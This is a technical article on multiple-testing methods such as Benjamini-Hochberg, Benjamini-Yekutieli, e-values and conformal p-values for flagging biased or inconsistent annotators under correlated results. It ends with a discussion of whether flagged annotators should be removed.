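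Agreement tests and length tests have no equivalent protection. The company can give annotators separate draws of gold questions, but it then can't compare colleagues directly on the same questions. Separate questions also don't remove the effects of a common briefing, and if annotators use the same AI assistant, it may favour the same kinds of response whatever the questions.

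## What does Benjamini-Hochberg still guarantee when test results are correlated?

BH still keeps the FDR within q when test results are correlated if each test looks for a fault in one direction only and no sound annotator's result is negatively correlated with anyone else's. Under weaker assumptions, the guaranteed limit on the FDR is higher. Searches for bias usually need two-sided tests, because the company doesn't know in advance which way an annotator leans. A counterexample in July 2026 showed that BH doesn't always control the FDR for correlated two-sided tests, as statisticians had long believed it did.

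### When correlation leaves the average unharmed

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH keeps the FDR at or below q × m0/m under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the sound annotators. In *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2024) define PRDS using events that rising p-values can cause but never undo, such as "at least 290 people have p-values above 0.01". For every sound annotator i, the probability of any such event, given that i's p-value is at most x, must not fall as x increases. This means that a low p-value for a sound annotator must not make high p-values more likely for the others.

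The proof repairs the step that needed independence. Sound annotator i adds at most q/m times the following sum to the FDR, where R is the number of people BH flags:

P(R = 1 | p-value ≤ q/m) + P(R = 2 | p-value ≤ 2q/m) + ... + P(R = m | p-value ≤ q)

Each term has a different condition, so the terms need not add up to 1. But "R is at most r − 1" is an event that rising p-values can only bring about. Under PRDS, therefore, each term is no larger than

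P(R ≤ r | p-value ≤ rq/m) − P(R ≤ r − 1 | p-value ≤ (r − 1)q/m)

When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the last probability, P(R ≤ m), which is 1.

For one-sided tests on normally distributed results, PRDS holds exactly when each sound annotator's result has a correlation of zero or more with every other annotator's, sound or faulty. The results of two faulty annotators may be negatively correlated with each other. Agreement rates over a few hundred questions are close to normal, and a test for low agreement is one-sided. A company that gives everyone the same gold questions therefore probably meets the condition, provided that faulty annotators also tend to miss the questions that sound annotators miss. The concise and thorough teams described earlier violate it because their results are negatively correlated.

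### What holds without positive dependence

Under any dependence between the tests, the FDR is at most q × m0/m multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. To see why, suppose a sound annotator's p-value falls between the thresholds for ranks r − 1 and r, which happens with probability q/m. BH can then flag this annotator only if it flags at least r annotators in total, so the false flag adds at most 1/r to the false discovery proportion. Summing over the ranks and the m0 sound annotators gives the bound.

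With 300 annotators the sum is 6.28, so at q = 0.10 the FDR could in principle reach 63%, or 57% if 30 annotators are faulty. It would reach this limit only if the list of flagged annotators were always just long enough to include a sound one, and the distributions known to produce this are far from normal.

Chi and colleagues looked for a tighter limit on the FDR under negative dependence, meaning that sound annotators are no more likely to have low p-values together than they would be if independent. If every annotator is sound, the FDR is at most 1.26 times q for any q up to 0.10. If some are faulty, the limit is q × (3.18 − ln q), however the faulty annotators' results depend on those of the sound ones. At q = 0.10 that is 55%, barely below the 57% limit that holds for 300 annotators under any dependence. The new limit doesn't grow with m, so it helps more with thousands of tests.

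Much of this pessimism comes from allowing for any possible pattern in the faulty annotators' results. Even if the sound annotators are independent of one another, the best general limit on the false discovery rate that Chi and colleagues cite is q × (1 − ln q), or 33% at q = 0.10. Some arrangements come close to this limit when q is small and there are many tests, but only if the faulty annotators' p-values depend on the sound annotators' p-values in a contrived way.

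The guarantee is much stronger when no annotator is anomalous and the test results are normally distributed. Lyu and Wang (2026), in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, show that one-sided tests with no positive correlations then have an FDR of at most 5.147% at q = 0.05. Their formula gives a limit of about 10.7% at q = 0.10. This result covers fixed trios of annotators who are each scored against their trio's average, if their ratings have normal errors. Strong negative correlation can't extend across a whole workforce, because if all pairs of 300 results have the same correlation, it can't be lower than −1/299.

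### Why two-sided tests are different

A two-sided test gives z-scores of 3 and −3 the same p-value, 0.0027. Suppose a sound annotator's z-score has a correlation of 0.3 with that of a biased colleague, whose z-score averages 2.4. If the sound annotator's z-score is 3, the colleague's averages 3.3, and if it is −3, the colleague's averages 1.5. The two signs are equally likely for a sound annotator, so learning that this annotator's p-value is 0.0027 raises the chance that the colleague's z-score lies between −1 and 1, which means a p-value above 0.3, from 8% to 15%. A low p-value for one annotator therefore makes a high one more likely for the other, which violates PRDS even though the correlation is positive.

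This matters for length tests, where an annotator may favour long or short answers. It also matters for position tests, unless the software randomises the order of answers separately for each annotator.

BH can fail to control the false discovery rate for two-sided tests on correlated normal results. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) shows this with a counterexample. Simulations had suggested that BH was safe for these tests whatever the correlations. Benjamini wrote in 2010 that there was "convincing simutheoretical evidence" for this, and later papers treated it as a conjecture. Dobriban gave GPT-5.6 Pro only the mathematical definition of the procedure and asked it to prove or disprove the claim. The model produced the counterexample, a proof and code for checking the final inequality with exact error bounds.

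The counterexample has three groups of z-scores that share a common factor W:

- 96% are sound, with z = 0.3W + noise.
- 1% are faulty, with z = 2.4 − 0.3W + noise.
- 3% are faulty, with z = 4.4 − 0.72W + noise.

The noise is independent for each person and gives every z-score a variance of 1. At q = 0.01, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 once the number of tests is large enough.

The opposite signs raise the false discovery rate. When W is large and positive, the sound z-scores move away from zero while the faulty ones move towards it, so false flags make up more of the list. When W is large and negative, the sound z-scores move equally far in the other direction, which a two-sided test treats the same way. The faulty z-scores become more extreme, so the list grows and BH loosens its threshold when more sound annotators are near it. Dobriban's proof adds up contributions from different ranges of W.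 Dividing each contribution by the probability of its range gives a lower bound on the average false discovery proportion in that range.

| Common factor W | Share of runs | Average false discovery proportion, at least |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to −3 | 0.13% | 8.9% |
| −3 to −2 | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| −2 to −1 | 13.6% | 1.4% |
| −1 to 1 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1 to 2 | 13.6% | 1.3% |
| 2 to 3 | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 3 to 4 | 0.13% | 39% |

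The proportion averages well below the 1% target in two-thirds of runs, but the rare extreme runs push the overall average above it.

The excess is only about 4% of q, and Dobriban's simulations showed it clearly only with 20,000 tests. With 5,000 or 10,000 tests, the results didn't establish whether the FDR was above 1%. Nobody knows whether this arrangement would exceed the target with 300 annotators.

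### How bad it can get

Dobriban asked whether the FDR always stays within some fixed multiple of q. Lei (2026) answers no in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* and constructs worse cases for every q, for both one-sided and two-sided tests. At q = 0.10, the worst-case FDR over all numbers of tests and all correlations is at least 1.21 times q for two-sided tests and 1.52 times q for one-sided tests. At q = 0.01, it is at least 1.36 and 1.83 times q, respectively.

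The one-sided figure comes from a short formula:

q × √(ln(1/q)) ÷ √π + q/2 + P(standard normal > √(2 ln(1/q)))

At q = 0.10 the three terms are 0.086, 0.050 and 0.016, which add up to 0.152, or 1.52 times q. This multiple grows without limit as q shrinks, but very slowly, reaching only about 2.7 at q = one in a million.

All the correlations in Lei's two-sided construction are positive. The sound annotators depend only slightly on the common factor, and the faulty ones depend on it completely. The strengths are chosen so that BH's threshold lands where sound annotators are most overrepresented. At q = 0.10, almost every flag is false in about 0.7% of runs. The one-sided construction needs negative correlations between sound and faulty annotators, because otherwise PRDS would hold and BH would keep the average share of false flags at or below q.

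Lei also proved that, for models with one common factor, the worst-case FDR is approximately q√(ln(1/q)) ÷ √π for one-sided tests, and half that for two-sided tests, when q is very small. He conjectures that the same rates hold for normally distributed results with any correlations. Both the proof and the conjecture concern the limit as q approaches zero, so neither bounds the FDR when q = 0.10.

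Other 2026 results narrow down when correlation can push BH's FDR above q. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (Zhang, 2026) proves that when every annotator is sound, BH with two-sided tests keeps the FDR within q under any correlations if q is small enough, though the proof doesn't establish how small. Lyu and Wang show that with a fixed number of one-sided tests and q approaching zero, the FDR's excess over q can persist only if some sound annotator's result becomes almost a copy, or a mirror image, of another annotator's. However, their explicit error bound contains the factor m0 × (m − 1)², which makes it useless for 300 annotators at any practical q. If the company knew all the correlations, it could bound the FDR more closely using *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (2026), which derives lower and upper limits for two-sided tests with a given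 correlation matrix.

When q is 0.10, the carefully tuned examples constructed so far have an FDR of 12% to 15%, but the only proven upper limit for 300 annotators with mixed correlations is the general one of 63%.

### Annotators in teams

Correlations that fade with distance are easier to control. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, consider tests in a fixed order and require

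size of correlation ≤ C ÷ [ln(distance + e)]^(1 + ε)

for some positive constants C and ε, where distance is the number of places between two tests. The FDR then has a limit that doesn't grow with m, for one-sided and two-sided tests and for correlations of either sign.

Annotators have no natural order, but BH ignores order, so the company can list them team by team. If the teams have a maximum size and different teams' results are independent, the condition holds, because people far apart on the list are uncorrelated. It fails if the teams keep growing. It also fails if something affects the whole company, such as a shared set of gold questions or an AI assistant that everyone uses, because the first and last people on the list are then as correlated as neighbours.

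Even for separate teams, the result has little practical use at this scale. In the paper's numerical examples, its limit on the FDR improves on the one for arbitrary dependence only above about 8,000 tests, and at q = 0.10 it levels off at 97% or more. Those examples use values of C up to 0.1, but teams of ten with a within-team correlation of 0.3 would need a C above 1. The simulated FDR, with every null hypothesis true, stayed between 9% and 11%. If the tests are one-sided and the correlations within teams are positive, the company doesn't need this theorem, because PRDS already guarantees an FDR of at most q.

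### The average and the single run

All these limits concern the average over repetitions. Correlation can leave that average alone and still make individual runs far worse.

Suppose all 300 annotators are sound, every pair of test results has a correlation of 0.3, and the tests are one-sided, with a high z-score counting against the annotator. A common-factor model gives each annotator z = √0.3 × W + √0.7 × e, where W is a standard normal factor shared by all annotators and e is standard normal noise drawn independently for each. This model satisfies positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), so Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 0.10 keeps the FDR at or below 10%.

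In a run where W is 2.5, the z-scores centre on √0.3 × 2.5, or 1.37, instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.84. BH then flags about 66 of the 300 people, all of whom are sound. With 66 flags, its p-value threshold is 0.10 × 66/300, or 0.022, which corresponds to a z-score of 2.01. About 22% of a normal curve with that centre and spread lies above 2.01, and 22% of 300 is 66.

In the same run, testing everyone at the 0.05 level would flag about 111 people, and Bonferroni at 0.10 would flag about two. The common factor produces many small p-values that don't reflect real faults, and BH loosens its threshold in response, so it flags more people by mistake.

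| Common factor W | Runs at least this extreme | People flagged, all sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | usually nobody |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | often a handful |
| 2.5 | 1 in 161 | about 66 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | about 150 |

When no annotator is anomalous, the FDR is the probability that BH flags anyone, which is roughly 7% to 8% here. The guarantee holds because BH flags nobody in more than nine runs out of ten, and a run that flags 66 annotators counts the same toward the FDR as a run that flags one.

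The size of the effect depends on the correlation. If the correlation is 0.19, as it was for the shared gold questions described earlier, a run at W = 2.5 would produce about 14 false flags instead of 66.

Such runs can still happen when some annotators are faulty. Suppose 30 of the 300 are faulty, their z-scores average 2.83, like those of the biased annotators in the first example, and the correlation between all annotators' results is still 0.3.

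| Common factor W | Faulty annotators flagged, of 30 | Sound annotators flagged, of 270 | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 0 | under 1% |
| 0 | 20 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 1 | 27 | 5 | 15% |
| 2 | 30 | 37 | 56% |
| 2.5 | 30 | 85 | 74% |

The FDR is about 8%, within its limit of 9%, but in few runs is the share of false flags close to that average. A typical list includes almost no sound annotators, but in about 3% of runs they make up more than half of the list. When W is low, the list is accurate but short, and most of the faulty annotators are not flagged.

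Kluger and Owen found the same contrast in simulations with 22,283 tests, a tenth of them real effects. The false discovery proportion had a long tail when the correlations came from a three-factor model of gene data, but it stayed near the target when the tests were in independent blocks of 100, even with a correlation of 0.5 inside each block. The FDR was below 10% in every case. Kluger and Owen also proved that when real effects are very rare and the tests share a common factor, the procedure can flag a substantial share of all tests, nearly all of them falsely.

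Correlation within small blocks does less harm because one block can't loosen the threshold for everyone. If a team of ten has an unlucky draw of W = 2.5 and the rest of the company doesn't, the BH threshold stays strict and the procedure will probably flag none of the ten. An influence on the whole workforce is therefore a greater risk than equally strong influences on separate small teams.

BH can also produce long lists of false findings on real data. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, shuffled the group labels in biological datasets so that any difference between groups was due to chance. In DNA methylation data, BH reported nothing in more than 95% of datasets, but in the others it sometimes reported up to 20% of all features. In metabolite data, with only about 65 features per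 dataset, it reported nothing in about 96% of datasets, but in some of the others it reported as many as 85% of the features. The researchers warn against assuming that hundreds of findings can't all be false.

### If the company runs the test once

A company that checks its annotators once gets a single value of W, so it can't rely on better runs to balance a bad one. If the check flags 66 annotators, the company shouldn't assume that six or seven are sound and the rest are faulty. A long list isn't evidence that at least some of the flags are right either, because a common factor can produce a long list by itself.

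The data do contain a warning sign. At W = 2.5, the z-scores of all 300 people centre on 1.37, and their average would rarely be so far from zero if the results were independent. The company can't tell from this alone whether it has drawn hard questions or has a workforce that really falls short of the standard. (Some procedures estimate the common factor and remove it before testing.)

A second check on fresh gold questions is more informative if the questions caused the correlation. A sound annotator has a 2.2% chance of falling below the same p-value threshold again, so on average one or two of the 66 would fail twice. A faulty annotator with an average z-score of 2.83 would fail again about 80% of the time.

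## Which methods allow for correlated results, and what do they cost?

A stricter threshold protects against any correlation, but it misses more of the faulty annotators. Other methods miss fewer by using something the company knows, such as who works on which team. We can compare the methods on the earlier example of 300 annotators, where 30 choose one side 60% of the time over 200 comparisons and BH at q = 0.10 catches 16 of the 30. Unless noted otherwise, the counts below are averages from a normal approximation for results that happen to be independent. Protection against correlation turns out to be unnecessary in that case, so a count below 16 shows how many more faulty annotators the company misses by using it.

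### A stricter target for any dependence

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) runs BH at the target q divided by the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m. For 300 annotators the sum is 6.28, so a target of 0.10 becomes 0.016. Dependence can raise BH's FDR by at most this factor, so BY keeps the FDR within 0.10 however the results are related.

In the example, BY catches about 7 of the 30 biased annotators. To catch 16, it would need about 290 comparisons per person instead of 200. Bonferroni at 0.10 catches between six and seven, and it also limits the chance of making even one false flag. BY is stricter than Bonferroni for lists of up to six names, because the number of names is then smaller than BY's correction factor of 6.28. BY is therefore a poor choice for a company that expects to find only a few faulty annotators.

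BY prevents most of the long lists of false flags described earlier. In the run where a common factor led BH to flag about 66 sound annotators, BY would usually flag none.

According to Nguyen and Fithian (2025), in *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model*, BY is rarely used in genomics and related fields, partly because people believe it is too strict for realistic data. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend it for tests on human annotators, although their aim is to decide whether a language model can replace the annotators. They set aside one annotator at a time and compare how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators. They chose BY because each annotator's score depends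 on the other annotators' labels. Their datasets have between 3 and 13 annotators, so BY's divisor is at most 3.2.

A less familiar option sacrifices much less power. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020) describes Blanchard and Roquain's family of rules, which includes BY and is valid under any dependence. BY spreads its error allowance over every possible list length, but the company can concentrate the allowance on the length it expects. If it chooses ten, the rule flags everyone with a p-value up to 0.10 × 10/300, or 0.0033, provided at least ten people qualify, and otherwise flags nobody. Each sound annotator then has at most a 0.0033 probability of being flagged, and a false flag adds at most 1/10 to the false discovery proportion, so each sound annotator contributes at most q/m to the FDR.

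This rule catches about 13 of the 30, nearly twice as many as BY. The company must choose the length before seeing the data, and if only eight people have tiny p-values, the rule flags none of them.

### Splitting a two-sided test

When an annotator may lean either way, BH can fail even if all the correlations are positive. The company can avoid this by running BH twice at q/2, once on one-sided p-values for leaning left and once on those for leaning right, and combining the lists. Each run has an FDR of at most q/2 if no sound annotator's result is negatively correlated with anyone else's. The false share of the combined list is at most the sum of the false shares of the two lists, so its FDR is at most q. Ramdas (2026), in *Anchored multiple testing*, uses this pair of runs as a starting point for a more powerful method.

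If 15 of the biased annotators lean left and 15 lean right, the two runs catch about 12 of the 30. If all 30 lean the same way, the loss in detections almost disappears, because one run contains all the evidence and its threshold loosens as a result.

### Using the team structure

A company may know which annotators' results could be related without knowing how strongly. Nguyen and Fithian represent this as a graph that links any two annotators whose results may be dependent. Their method, IndBH, runs BH on every set of annotators with no links between them, treating everyone else's p-value as 1. It flags any annotator flagged in at least one of these runs. IndBH is identical to BH when no annotators are linked, and to Bonferroni when every annotator is linked to every other.

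When annotators are in separate teams, IndBH loosens its threshold according to how many teams contain someone with a small p-value, whereas BH counts every person with a small p-value. One team with an unlucky draw of questions therefore can't loosen the IndBH threshold by itself.

IndBH catches fewer faulty annotators when they are concentrated in a few teams. With 30 teams of ten and one biased annotator in each, it catches about 16 of the 30, as BH does. If all 30 belong to three teams, it catches about ten. A refined version, which sets each annotator's threshold by counting everyone flagged in the other teams, catches about 12. The refinement must start from IndBH's flags, because a version that reruns BH without the annotator's teammates can exceed the target false discovery rate with as few as three tests.

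For one-sided tests on normally distributed results, only negatively correlated pairs need links. A company could link its concise team to its thorough team and leave out links for positive correlations that come from shared gold questions. But the guarantee depends on the graph including every required link. If people on different teams copy the same AI assistant, results that the company treats as independent may be correlated.

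### Calibrating each threshold

Conditional calibration also uses the size of the correlations. When results are independent, each sound annotator contributes at most q/m to the FDR. Fithian and Lei instead calculate that contribution from the known correlations.

For each annotator, the method removes from everyone else's z-score the part that the correlation predicts, and holds the remainders fixed. It then varies the annotator's z-score over every value that a sound annotator could produce. If a colleague's correlation with the annotator is 0.3, raising the annotator's z-score from 0 to 3 raises the colleague's by 0.9. The method reruns BH at each value and averages the results to find the annotator's contribution to the false discovery rate. It loosens or tightens that annotator's cutoff to keep the contribution within q/m.

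The calibrated methods lose little power. In simulations with 1,000 tests and ten real effects, some with correlations of 0.5 within blocks of 20 tests, calibrated BH found slightly more effects than BH, and calibrated BY came close to BH. Another simulation compared 100 groups with the same control group, much as a company might compare annotators with one reference group. The calibrated methods also lost little power in that simulation, but knockoffs found almost no effects.

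The main difficulty is that the company must know the correlations. It could estimate those from shared gold questions using the overlap between people's questions, but it has no comparable formula for those from a shared briefing. The guarantee also assumes the correlations are correct, so it doesn't strictly hold when they are estimated.

The method occasionally has to drop some flagged annotators at random, because the cutoffs flagged fewer people than the number used in calibration. Ramdas needed this step in only six of 67,000 simulated datasets. Even so, a manager would struggle to justify choosing at random which annotators stay flagged.

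### E-values and closed testing

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. The winnings from a fair bet are an example. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets a fifth of the current total on left before each of an annotator's choices. The total is multiplied by 1.2 after a left choice and by 0.8 after a right choice. If the annotator ignores position, the total doesn't grow on average. If the annotator chooses left 120 times and right 80 times, the gambler ends with about $56. A second gambler who bets on right in the same way loses nearly everything. The average of the two totals, about 28, is an e-value for a lean in either direction.

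e-BH, the e-value version of BH, finds the largest k for which k annotators have e-values of at least m/(qk), and flags those k. Each false flag adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion, and 1/k is at most q/m times that annotator's e-value. A sound annotator's e-value averages at most 1, so each sound annotator contributes at most q/m to the FDR. This bound holds under any dependence without a harmonic-sum correction.

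E-BH still requires strong evidence. With 300 annotators and q = 0.10, a 120 to 80 split gives an e-value of 28, which is enough only on a list of at least 107 names. The same split has a p-value of about 0.006, which is enough for BH on a list of about 18. In the example, e-BH flags only a handful of the 30.

In closed testing, the analyst calculates an e-value for every possible group of annotators, testing the hypothesis that everyone in the group is sound. A list of flagged annotators is acceptable if, for every group, the share of the list that belongs to the group is at most q times the group's e-value. The truly sound annotators are one of these groups, so the false discovery proportion is at most q times their e-value. That e-value averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most q. Three hundred annotators form about 2³⁰⁰ groups, but sorting usually makes the number of checks manageable.

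Ramdas uses this idea to add names to lists from existing methods, including BH, BY and the calibrated version of BH. BH leaves part of its error allowance unused when some annotators are faulty. His "anchored" version of BH gives each group S the e-value

(share of BH's list in S) ÷ q + (1 − size of S ÷ m) × (any other e-value for S)

The first term averages at most the size of S divided by m, and the second term makes up the rest. The list from BH always passes, and the extra evidence may allow a longer list. The dependence conditions are the same as for BH.

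The gains from anchoring are large only when most null hypotheses are false. In a simulation with 100 independent tests at q = 0.05, the best anchored version raised the share of real effects found from 89.5% to 96.6% when 90% of the tests had real effects, but added nothing when 10% or 50% did. Anchoring BY gave a similar pattern.

Ramdas also proves a limit for anchored versions that average simple scores. If BH flags b of m annotators, these versions can add only fewer than b²/(m − b) more. With 300 annotators, they can't add anyone to a list of 16 or fewer, and can add at most one person to a list of 17 to 23. A company that expects one annotator in ten to be faulty would gain almost nothing.

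### Ranking annotators against trusted colleagues

A conformal p-value comes from ranking an annotator's anomaly score against the scores of a trusted group. All annotators are compared with the same group, so their p-values are correlated. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2022) that this correlation is a form of positive dependence (PRDS) under which BH controls the FDR.

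Comparing annotators with a trusted group also cancels out any factor that affects everyone's score equally. If the trusted group answers the same hard questions as the annotators being tested, all the scores fall together and the ranks stay the same, so BH's guarantee holds whether the questions drawn are hard or easy.

This method requires a large trusted group, because a small group can't produce small p-values. At q = 0.10, flagging 16 annotators requires at least 187 trusted annotators, and flagging only one requires at least 2,999. Splitting each trusted annotator's history into many pieces doesn't solve the problem, because pieces from the same person resemble one another more than they resemble another annotator's work.

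The trusted group must also be exchangeable with the sound annotators under test, meaning that swapping their scores would not change any probabilities. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the fundamental property that conformal methods need. Exchangeability fails if the trusted group had different instructions. It also fails if the company picked its best performers, because an ordinary sound annotator would then look odd beside them. Each score should come from the same number of comparisons, since scores based on fewer comparisons are more extreme.

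Even with a suitable group, the guarantee holds only on average over the trusted groups the company might have recruited. Suppose it has 187 trusted annotators and flags anyone more anomalous than all of them. This rule flags 1.4 of the 270 sound annotators on average, but for one trusted group in twenty, it flags more than four on average. A company that keeps using such a group gets this higher rate of false flags at every check. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of trusted groups, such as 90%, though they sometimes have less power.

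### Subtracting the shared influence

The company can also remove a common factor from the results before testing. For shared gold questions, it can subtract from each answer's score the share of all annotators who got that question right. A hard set of questions then doesn't lower anyone's score. In the earlier example, this removes nearly all of the 0.19 correlation. It also makes the same shortfall about 11% larger relative to the noise, because question difficulty no longer adds to that noise.

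When the cause is unknown, the company can subtract the median z-score from each annotator's z-score and divide by the remaining spread, much as the empirical null does. Suppose 30 of 300 annotators are faulty, with an average z-score of 2.83, and everyone's results have a correlation of 0.3. If the company estimates the spread correctly, BH then catches about 24 of the 30 and flags fewer than two sound annotators, whatever the common factor was. Without the correction, BH flagged 85 sound annotators when the common factor was 2.5. The median works better than the mean in this example because the faulty annotators shift it only about half as far.

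Subtraction changes the null hypothesis from "this annotator meets a 70% standard" to "this annotator does no worse than their colleagues." If the company subtracts each team's average, a fault shared by the whole team disappears from the individual tests. The 60 annotators whose leader taught them to prefer shorter answers would all look normal. That is fair to them as individuals, but the company would still train the reward model on their labels.

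In small teams, subtracting the team's average also shifts the scores of normal annotators when one member is anomalous. If one member of a team of five has an average z-score of 2.83, subtracting the team's average and rescaling lowers it to 2.5 and moves the scores of the four normal annotators by about 0.6 in the opposite direction.

### Testing teams before their members

Testing each team separately can find the faults that subtraction hides. Suppose the company has 15 teams of 20, and every member of one team chooses left 53% of the time over 200 comparisons. Each person's expected z-score is about 0.85, so BH on individuals would miss nearly all of them. The team's 4,000 pooled comparisons have an expected z-score of 3.8. The team's p-value would fall below 0.0067, the strictest BH threshold for 15 teams, about 86% of the time. This assumes that the software randomises sides separately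 for each person.

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2026) estimates how many members of a group are outliers, but does not identify which ones. It uses closed testing to compare groups of scores with a reference set. If the test rejects every group that contains more than 14 members of a team of 20, at least six of the team are outliers, with confidence of, for example, 90%. This guarantee holds for all subsets at once, so the company can choose which team to examine after seeing the data.

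If the company then tests individuals in the flagged teams, it should use a stricter target, because a team flagged by chance is likely to contain people whose p-values are small by chance. One standard correction multiplies q by the share of teams flagged, so after flagging three of 15 teams, the company would test their members at 0.02 instead of 0.10. This limits the share of false flags, averaged across the flagged teams, when the teams' results are independent.

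### Weekly checks

None of these corrections accounts for running the same check every week. Suppose the 30 biased annotators stay, everyone makes 200 new comparisons a week, and BH runs weekly at q = 0.10. Each weekly list meets the 10% false discovery rate target. Over a year, though, BH will flag nearly all 30 biased annotators and about 70 of the 270 sound ones at least once, so about 70% of the names on the combined list will be sound annotators.

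Retesting each person's whole history every week doesn't avoid the problem, because a sound annotator has about a 32% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 at least once in a year.

The simplest solution is to test less often and divide the error allowance. Four quarterly runs at q = 0.025 keep the FDR of the combined list within 0.10, because the combined list's false share can't exceed the sum of the separate lists' false shares. Each run also has 2,600 comparisons per person, enough to catch nearly everyone who chooses one side 60% of the time and most of those who do so 55% of the time. However, testing quarterly can delay a flag by up to three months.

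E-values allow weekly checks because a sound annotator's running total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often the company looks. An annotator who chooses one side 60% of the time takes about 260 comparisons to reach 100, the cutoff for a list of 30, and about 430 to reach 3,000, the cutoff for a list of one. These take two or three weeks of work. The bet must suit the size of the bias. If an annotator chooses left 55% of the time, the total doesn't grow at all with a stake of one-fifth, but it reaches 100 after about 1,060 comparisons with a stake of one-tenth.

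The company can run e-BH on these totals and act in whichever week it likes. The guarantee covers that week's list, but not a list that combines names from multiple weeks.

| Method | What it assumes | Cost with 300 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| BH | Independence, or one-sided tests with no harmful negative correlation | Catches 16 of 30 |
| BY | Nothing about dependence | Catches 7 of 30 |
| Rule for lists of ten or more | Nothing about dependence, but a list length chosen in advance | Catches 13 of 30; flags nobody if fewer than ten qualify |
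| BH at q/2 in each direction | Normal results, with no negative correlation between a sound annotator and anyone else | Catches 12 of 30 if leans are evenly split |
| IndBH | A complete graph of possible dependence | Catches 10 to 16 of 30, depending on how the faulty annotators are spread over teams |
| Conditional calibration | Known correlations | Little power lost; rarely, random removal of names |
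| E-BH | Valid e-values, with any dependence | Catches a handful of 30, but allows weekly looks |
| Anchored BH | Same as BH | Usually adds nobody when one annotator in ten is faulty |
| Conformal p-values with BH | Trusted group exchangeable with sound annotators | 187 trusted people for a list of 16; 2,999 for a list of one |
| Subtracting team or question effects | An influence that affects everyone in the group equally | Hides faults that the group shares |
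| Testing teams first | Independent results between teams | Finds shared faults, but a second test must identify individuals |

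## Should a flagged annotator be removed?

A flag shows that an annotator's results differ from what the null hypothesis predicts, but not why. Someone who often disagrees with the gold answers may be careless, but they may also have misread the instructions, know the subject better than whoever wrote the answers, or hold different values. A team whose leader taught it a different rule would fail an agreement test just as careless workers do.

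If the software randomises which side each response appears on separately for each annotator, a failed position test points to habit, haste or a badly designed form. If an annotator fails an agreement or length test, the company has to look for the cause before deciding what to do.

### Ordinary annotators are often inconsistent

Inconsistency may seem like the safest reason to remove someone, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues measured it in PRISM, whose participants scored responses on a 100-point scale, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), a set of 150 prompts with 100 people's ratings of how harmful each one is.

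The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms participant on 36.7%. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

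Both medians may overstate the problem. PRISM participants scored several models' answers to the same prompt, and the researchers matched items by prompt, so some pairs may be different answers that deserved different scores. Among 683 near-duplicate pairs, the rate was 19.9%. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three equivalent pairs, people's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

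A second measure, which the researchers applied to PluriHarms, doesn't need repeated items. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings are no more alike within a theme than across themes.

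The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would make the dataset stricter as well as less noisy. However, a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a careful annotator who distinguishes them may also get a high ratio.

The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts when five people judge each one, but its appendix suggests a smaller effect. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the five were drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 prompts when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure matches only the sum of the two. PluriHarms also deliberately favours prompts that people disagree about, on which a verdict flips easily.

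The ratios formed a continuous spread, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency. *PluriHarms* reports that traits help explain who disagrees with whom, so disagreement and inconsistency seem to have different sources. If inconsistency is this widespread, removing a few annotators will leave most of it in the data.

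Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by these measures improves a reward model. They also note that consistency checks miss people who read the criteria differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will pass, even if the company meant "informative".

### What the annotator is there to do

Whether dissent counts against an annotator depends on the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes three.

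In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. A dissenter has then given a wrong answer, and the company can overrule or remove anyone who diverges too much.

When annotators serve as a source of evidence on a factual question, such as whether a medication dose is right, the company should look for expertise, and disagreement with other competent people is a reason to doubt an annotator. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, a dissenter's answer is part of the evidence, and removing dissenters makes the community look more united than it is.

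In the third role, annotators have some authority of their own because they represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature. A company that removes them for disagreeing with it undermines the reason for consulting them. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat, and advises against validating work in this role with gold answers or agreement between annotators.

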